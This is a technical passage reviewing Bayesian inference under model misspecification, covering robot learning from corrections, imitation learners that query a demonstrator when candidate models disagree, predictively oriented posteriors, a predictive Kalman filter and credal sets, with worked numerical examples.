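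Another 12 people then corrected the robot by pushing it as it moved. In two tasks it carried the cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each pair had one task in which the robot could represent the feature people were correcting and one in which it couldn't. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot tended to treat corrections it couldn't represent as corrections to features it could. Estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced this unintended learning and made no significant difference when the robot could represent the correction. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when $\beta$ was estimated, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

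This check would probably miss the weekday demonstrator. With a cost of 0 for A and 1 for B, choosing A on five days in seven corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.92, which describes a person who moderately prefers A and sometimes lapses at random. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise. They expect the problem to get worse as the hypotheses become more flexible, because more of them can then explain any single demonstration. The robot would need a larger and more varied set of demonstrations to detect that no single hypothesis explains them all.

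### From lists of candidates to trained networks

Cohen and colleagues' theorems require a list of candidates with exact posterior weights, and a neural network provides neither. Pituk and colleagues found that common approximations lose information when data arrive in portions, and an imitator gets its data one answer at a time. Asking the demonstrator when models disagree is easier to transfer to neural networks. Cohen and colleagues report that in 2019 Menda and colleagues let the demonstrator take over when an ensemble of imitators disagreed, and found that this made the imitator more robust. In a 2017 system by Zhang and Cho, the imitator instead asked when a separate model predicted a large error. Both studies used environments that restart.

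A large network is less restricted than the three candidates in the weekday example, and it can learn the weekday rule if it receives the date and has enough examples. Missing information is a more likely cause of trouble, as in the earlier house-price example. Rohatgi and colleagues list other practical causes, including policies that use only the current state when the expert uses the whole history, and small models trained to copy large ones.

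It is therefore still a conjecture that a trained network would stop asking about behaviour it can't represent. Bobu and colleagues' robot had hand-built features, Rohatgi and colleagues' results are theorems, and the travel agency had the true policy on its list. A direct test would be to train an ensemble to imitate the weekday demonstrator without access to the date, let it ask only when its members disagree, and record whether the questions stop before the weekend errors do.

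## 2020 to 2026: posteriors that stay uncertain when the model is wrong

Disagreement vanishes in a wrong model because of what Bayes' rule optimizes. In the interpretation that Jewson reviews, the posterior is the distribution $q$ over parameters that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

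The left term is the average loss of single models drawn from $q$. The right term is the penalty for moving away from the prior, which shrinks as $n$ grows. An average of separate losses is lowest when all the weight is on the model with the lowest loss, even if that model predicts badly.

Now take the average over models before the logarithm:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

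The left term is now the loss of the averaged prediction, so models that predict badly on their own can have a low loss when averaged. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) call the distribution that minimizes this quantity the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior.

For the fair coin with two hypotheses about the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, the Bayes posterior predicts a probability of 0.8 after 55 heads and 45 tails. The PrO posterior puts 58% of its weight on 0.8 and 42% on 0.2, so it predicts 0.55. More tosses bring both weights closer to one half.

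SafeBayes took the opposite approach to McLatchie and colleagues, who want the best prediction and therefore aim for a model average that predicts better than any of its members. Grünwald and van Ommen wanted the best single model and treated such an average as a symptom of misspecification.

Before the idea had its current name, Masegosa (2020) and Morningstar and colleagues (2022) developed similar objectives within PAC-Bayes theory, which derives bounds on how badly a randomized predictor will do on new data. According to McLatchie and colleagues, both methods used only the logarithmic score and approximated the score as well as the posterior to keep the computation feasible. McLatchie and colleagues allow any proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts), add an adjustable weight on the data, and aim to sample from the exact minimizer.

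### When the spread remains

Whether the PrO posterior concentrates depends on whether averaging the model's members improves prediction. McLatchie and colleagues call a wrong model trivially misspecified if no average of its members predicts better than the best single member.

| Model class | Limit of the PrO posterior | Prediction compared with the ordinary posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the source | The true model | Difference shrinks to zero |
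| Wrong, averaging doesn't help | The best-fitting model | Difference shrinks to zero |
| Wrong, averaging helps | The best average | Strictly better with enough data |
| Wrong, but some average equals the source | That average | Approaches the truth, while the ordinary prediction doesn't |

The argument for the strict advantage relies on the gap in expected loss between the best average and the best single model. The PrO posterior's expected loss exceeds that of the best average by at most the sum of a prior penalty and a sampling error term, both of which shrink roughly like $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. Once this sum is less than a quarter of the gap, and the ordinary posterior's expected loss is within a quarter of the gap from that of the best single model, the PrO posterior has the lower expected loss, by at least half the gap.

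The theorem assumes independent data and a prior that gives enough probability to the relevant models. McLatchie and colleagues prove that the PrO posterior converges, as well as its prediction, when some average of the models equals the distribution that generated the data and different distributions over the parameters give different predictions.

A short calculation connects this with the condition for safe updating from the discussion of flattening and sharpening. Start with all the weight on the best-fitting model $\tilde\theta$ and move a small share $\varepsilon$ to another model $\theta$. The expected log loss then changes at the rate

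$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\tilde\theta)}\right].$$

Averaging helps exactly when the expected ratio exceeds 1 for some $\theta$, which is also when updating at $T = 1$ is unsafe. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.75. Putting two-thirds of the weight on 0.8 and one-third on 0.2 gives the correct prediction of 0.6.

For a Gaussian with a fixed noise variance, the ratio exceeds 1 only if the true noise is larger than the assumed noise. If the assumed noise is too large, averaging would widen the predictions further, so the PrO posterior concentrates on a single centre and the forecast stays too wide. Predictive scoring therefore doesn't correct the case in which Gaussian process regression needed cooling.

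It does correct the model that fits a Gaussian of variance 1 to two clusters at −3 and 3. With enough data, half the posterior weight settles near −3 and half near 3. The average of the two Gaussians equals the true distribution, so the extra log loss falls from 5.5 bits to zero. Posterior disagreement approaches 0.99 bits, whereas under the Bayes posterior it was 0.00007 bits after 10,000 observations.

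### Particles that divide up the data

The PrO posterior has no explicit formula. With the logarithmic score and the weighting used above, it satisfies

$$q(\theta) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta)}{p_q(y_i)}\right), \qquad p_q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p(y\mid\theta)\big],$$

where the unknown $q$ appears on both sides. McLatchie and colleagues therefore approximate it with a group of parameter settings, called particles, that move together. At each step, the sampler does the following:

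1. It uses the other particles to estimate the averaged prediction $p_q(y_i)$ for every observation.
2. It moves each particle in a direction that improves the group's score, and also towards regions that the prior favours.
3. It adds random noise, as in Langevin dynamics.

After an initial period, the sampler pools the particles' positions over many steps.

In step 2, an observation's influence on a particle is proportional to $p(y_i\mid\theta)/p_q(y_i)$. If half the particles are at −3 and half at 3, then for a particle at 3, an observation at 3 has a weight of 2 and an observation at −3 has a weight of about 0.00000003. Each particle therefore responds almost entirely to the cluster nearest to it. A sampler for the Bayes posterior gives every observation a weight of 1, which pulls every particle towards zero.

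### Boundaries, putts and galaxies

In one experiment, McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 points uniformly from a square. Points always had label 0 in the top-left quarter and label 1 in the bottom-right quarter. In the other two quarters, the label was a coin flip. The model was logistic regression, which divides the square with one straight boundary. The Bayes posterior concentrated on a single boundary and was overconfident in the quarters with random labels. The PrO posterior kept several boundaries and came close to the true probabilities. Even two boundaries, one vertical and one horizontal, can do this because they agree in the two predictable quarters and disagree in the random ones.

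The largest real dataset contained about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. A regression model with 21 parameters predicted each object's redshift, a measure of how far its light has shifted towards red, from its brightness in several colours. Most redshifts are low, with a long tail of high ones that the Gaussian noise assumption doesn't fit. In tenfold cross-validation, the Bayes posterior's prediction intervals meant to cover more than 90% of outcomes were systematically too narrow. The PrO posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss.

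McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on house prices from 506 Boston districts, which are dependent data that the theorem excludes. The model predicts each district's median price from its neighbours' prices through a single coefficient. The ordinary posterior had one peak. The PrO posterior had a large peak between 0.8 and 1.0 and a smaller one between 1.2 and 1.4. They attribute the smaller peak to expensive districts surrounded by cheaper ones. The PrO posterior also predicted left-out districts better than the ordinary posterior did. But the dataset records every median price above \$50,000 as \$50,000, which creates a second cluster of prices, so part of the structure in the PrO posterior comes from how the prices were recorded.

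A third dataset recorded whether professional golfers holed 5,988 putts from different distances. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The data can't establish this because each putt is recorded only as holed or missed. At any distance, two equal groups with success rates of 40% and 80% produce the same records as one group with a rate of 60%. The two peaks are evidence that no single logistic curve fits the success rates well, but a single curve of another shape could explain the peaks without two groups.

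### What the remaining spread means

McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight that a PrO posterior gives to a parameter value as reflecting the share of the data that the value describes best, not the probability that the value is correct. In the two-cluster example, a million observations identify the source almost perfectly, and the remaining 0.99 bits of disagreement reflect the variety in the data.

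Posterior disagreement therefore no longer measures ignorance. In the square with random labels, the vertical and horizontal boundaries disagree by almost a full bit exactly where only noise is left to predict. A system that sends uncertain inputs to a person or requests more labels would waste effort there.

Computation is another drawback. Unlike a Bayes posterior, a PrO posterior generally can't be updated from a new observation alone, because that observation changes the averaged prediction, which changes the influence of all the earlier observations. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions of their sampler are infeasible for models with many parameters, generally need a lot of computation and have to be tuned carefully.

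The guarantee is also weaker when the model is correct. In ordinary parametric models the posterior narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the proof for PrO posteriors guarantees only $1/n^{1/4}$. At that rate, halving the guaranteed width takes 16 times as much data rather than four times. McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the weight their proof places on the data, and note that similar proofs for other posteriors give the same rate.

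No model in their experiments was close to the size of a neural network. Large networks may also have a problem that a model with 21 parameters doesn't. If every sampled network gives every training label a probability close to 1, the loss of the average and the average of the losses are both close to zero. Predictive scoring then provides almost no extra reason to keep the sampled networks different from each other, even if they are all wrong about new inputs in the same way.

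### Missing physics and moving targets

Engineers often fit simplified physical equations to a single set of measurements and use them to predict what will happen under conditions they haven't measured. White, Bandy and Portone (2025) tested predictive scoring on such problems in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, with $q$ restricted to a Gaussian. They first fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from a curve. As they made the curve bend more, the width of the standard posterior hardly changed, while the posterior from predictive scoring became wider.

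The result depends on what counts as one observation. If all 40 points form a single observation, each line in the average must fit the whole set. If the points are scored separately, as McLatchie and colleagues do with independent data, different lines can fit different points. White and colleagues tried separate scoring as an approximation, because joint densities are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Separate scoring raised the sum of the two parameter variances from 0.435 to 1.956.

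Their other test concerned a contaminant carried by groundwater. The fitted equation left out dispersion, the extra spreading caused by uneven ground. The standard posterior, fitted to concentrations at 64 places, became narrow around wrong values for the flow speed and the diffusion rate. The predictive version gave less biased estimates, and its wider intervals covered the measurements. White and colleagues then added an adjustable term for the missing physics. This improved the standard posterior's predictions, but the posterior remained overconfident.

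Estimating the predictive loss takes many samples, and each one requires a run of the physical model. White and colleagues compared sampled estimates with the exact value for the straight-line problem. With 100 samples, the error was at most about 20% for the standard loss but could reach about 600% for the predictive loss, which needed 10,000 samples. The likelihood of 40 measurements is close to zero for most parameter values and very large for a few, so a small sample can easily miss the values that dominate the average.

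Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, developed an approximation for tracking that needs much less computation. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity that changes over time, such as an object's position, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the quantity's next value and corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Shen and colleagues use the predictive score for the correction and summarize the result as a Gaussian, which becomes the starting point for the next step. The method has no settings to tune, and they report that it needs about as much computation as existing filters.

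The next table applies their formula to one correction. The predicted position is 0 with variance 1, and the measurement noise also has variance 1.

| Measurement | Kalman mean | Kalman variance | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 3.20 |

After a surprising measurement, the predictive filter becomes less certain and moves its estimate less, whereas the Kalman filter's variance doesn't depend on how surprising the measurement is. Shen and colleagues prove that the predictive filter's mean never moves further than the Kalman filter's in a single correction, and that in one dimension its variance is never smaller. The top row shows that the predictive filter is more cautious even when the measurement matches the prediction.

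The Gaussian summary limits what the filter can represent. For the two clusters, its best possible prediction is $N(0, 10)$, which still loses 0.67 bits per observation. McLatchie and colleagues show that PrO posteriors also concentrate in a wrong model when averaging doesn't help, so Shen and colleagues' claim that they concentrate if and only if the model is well specified is too strong.

### Several priors, several likelihoods

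Another way to preserve uncertainty is to avoid choosing a single model. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a user considers acceptable, without weights for how plausible each one is. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) start with a few priors and a few likelihoods for a neural network and include all their weighted averages. They approximate one posterior for each prior-likelihood pair, so three priors and three likelihoods require nine posteriors. The method then produces a set of predictions for each new input.

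Caprio and colleagues use the highest and lowest entropy in this set to separate ignorance from noise. If the set runs from 99/1 to 1/99, its entropies range from 0.08 to 1 bit. They report that their method predicts vehicle motion and controls an artificial pancreas better than an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, and acknowledge that it needs extra computation.

Under the conditions of the classical theorems, the part of this uncertainty that comes from different priors would vanish as data accumulates, because posteriors with the same likelihood concentrate on the same best-fitting model. The part that comes from different likelihoods can remain however much data arrives. In the two-cluster example, likelihoods with variances of 1 and 10 would lead to the predictions $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,10)$. The lasting disagreement correctly shows that the choice of likelihood matters, but neither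 prediction nor any average of them has peaks at −3 and 3. How well the set protects against misspecification therefore depends on which likelihoods the user thought to include.

Most of the remedies in Jewson's review keep one model and change how it learns. Besides learning rates and corrections to the posterior's width, they include losses that limit the influence of outliers. The log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so one extreme value can determine the result. For example, fitting a Gaussian of variance 1 to 100 observations at 0 and one at 1,000 puts its centre at 9.9. A loss derived from the $\beta$-divergence multiplies each observation's influence on the estimate by $p(y\mid\theta)^\beta$, which practically removes the outlier's effect and leaves the centre at 0.

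Such losses work well when most of the data fit the model. With two equal clusters and $\beta = 0.5$, there are two equally good centres, near −3 and 3. As with the fair coin, the posterior would usually become almost certain of one of them and treat half the data as outliers. Jewson also points out that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the best parameter unchanged but alters the posterior's width. A user therefore has to calibrate the scale of the loss before interpreting that width as uncertainty.

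Sensitivity analysis, an older approach in the review, repeats the calculation with slightly different models and checks whether the conclusions change. Parameters often mean different things in different models, so comparing predictions can be easier. A credal set does something similar within a single method. Jewson mentions predictively oriented posteriors only as related work and doesn't compare them with the other remedies.

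### Would an imitator keep asking?

Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its credible candidates disagree, so it might keep asking if the posterior stays spread out. The answer below is an inference from the formulas above, not a reported result. It uses the earlier demonstrator, who chooses A on weekdays and B at weekends, and the three candidates that choose A with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

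If the score treats each day as one observation, it depends only on the average probability of A. The demonstrator chooses A on five days in seven, and many weightings of the candidates give an average of 5/7. The prior penalty selects the most even of these weightings, about 26%, 33% and 41%. All three candidates remain credible, and the imitator keeps asking on two-thirds of days forever.

But it would do the same if one of its candidates were exactly right. Suppose another demonstrator chooses A at random with probability 2/3 every day. Equal weights on the three candidates also average to 2/3, so they score the same as full weight on the correct candidate, and the prior penalty then favours the equal weights. The convergence result for PrO posteriors doesn't apply here because it requires different weightings to give different predictions, which they don't always do for single yes-or-no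 actions.

Treating a whole week as one observation removes the ambiguity, provided that the imitator sees complete weeks.

| Demonstrator | Unit of scoring | Weights on 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | Share of days it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 2/3, at random | Day | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2/3 |
| A on weekdays, B at weekends | Day | 26%, 33%, 41% | 2/3 |
| A with probability 2/3, at random | Week | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 |
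| A on weekdays, B at weekends | Week | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 |

With weekly scoring, the imitator correctly stops asking the random demonstrator questions, but it also stops asking the one who follows the calendar. Her weeks are all identical, and the 2/3 candidate gives that sequence a higher probability than either of the others does. No average of the candidates can do better, so the misspecification is trivial and the PrO posterior collapses just as the Bayes posterior does. The imitator treats the two demonstrators the same way under both units of scoring.

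Even the imitator that keeps asking is wrong on a third of weekend days, because it chooses A on the days when it doesn't ask.

Weekly scoring would help with a demonstrator whose habits change from week to week. If she chooses A every day in half of the weeks and with probability 1/3 each day in the others, no single candidate predicts both kinds of week. The PrO posterior would keep half its weight on each of the two matching candidates, and the imitator would keep asking.
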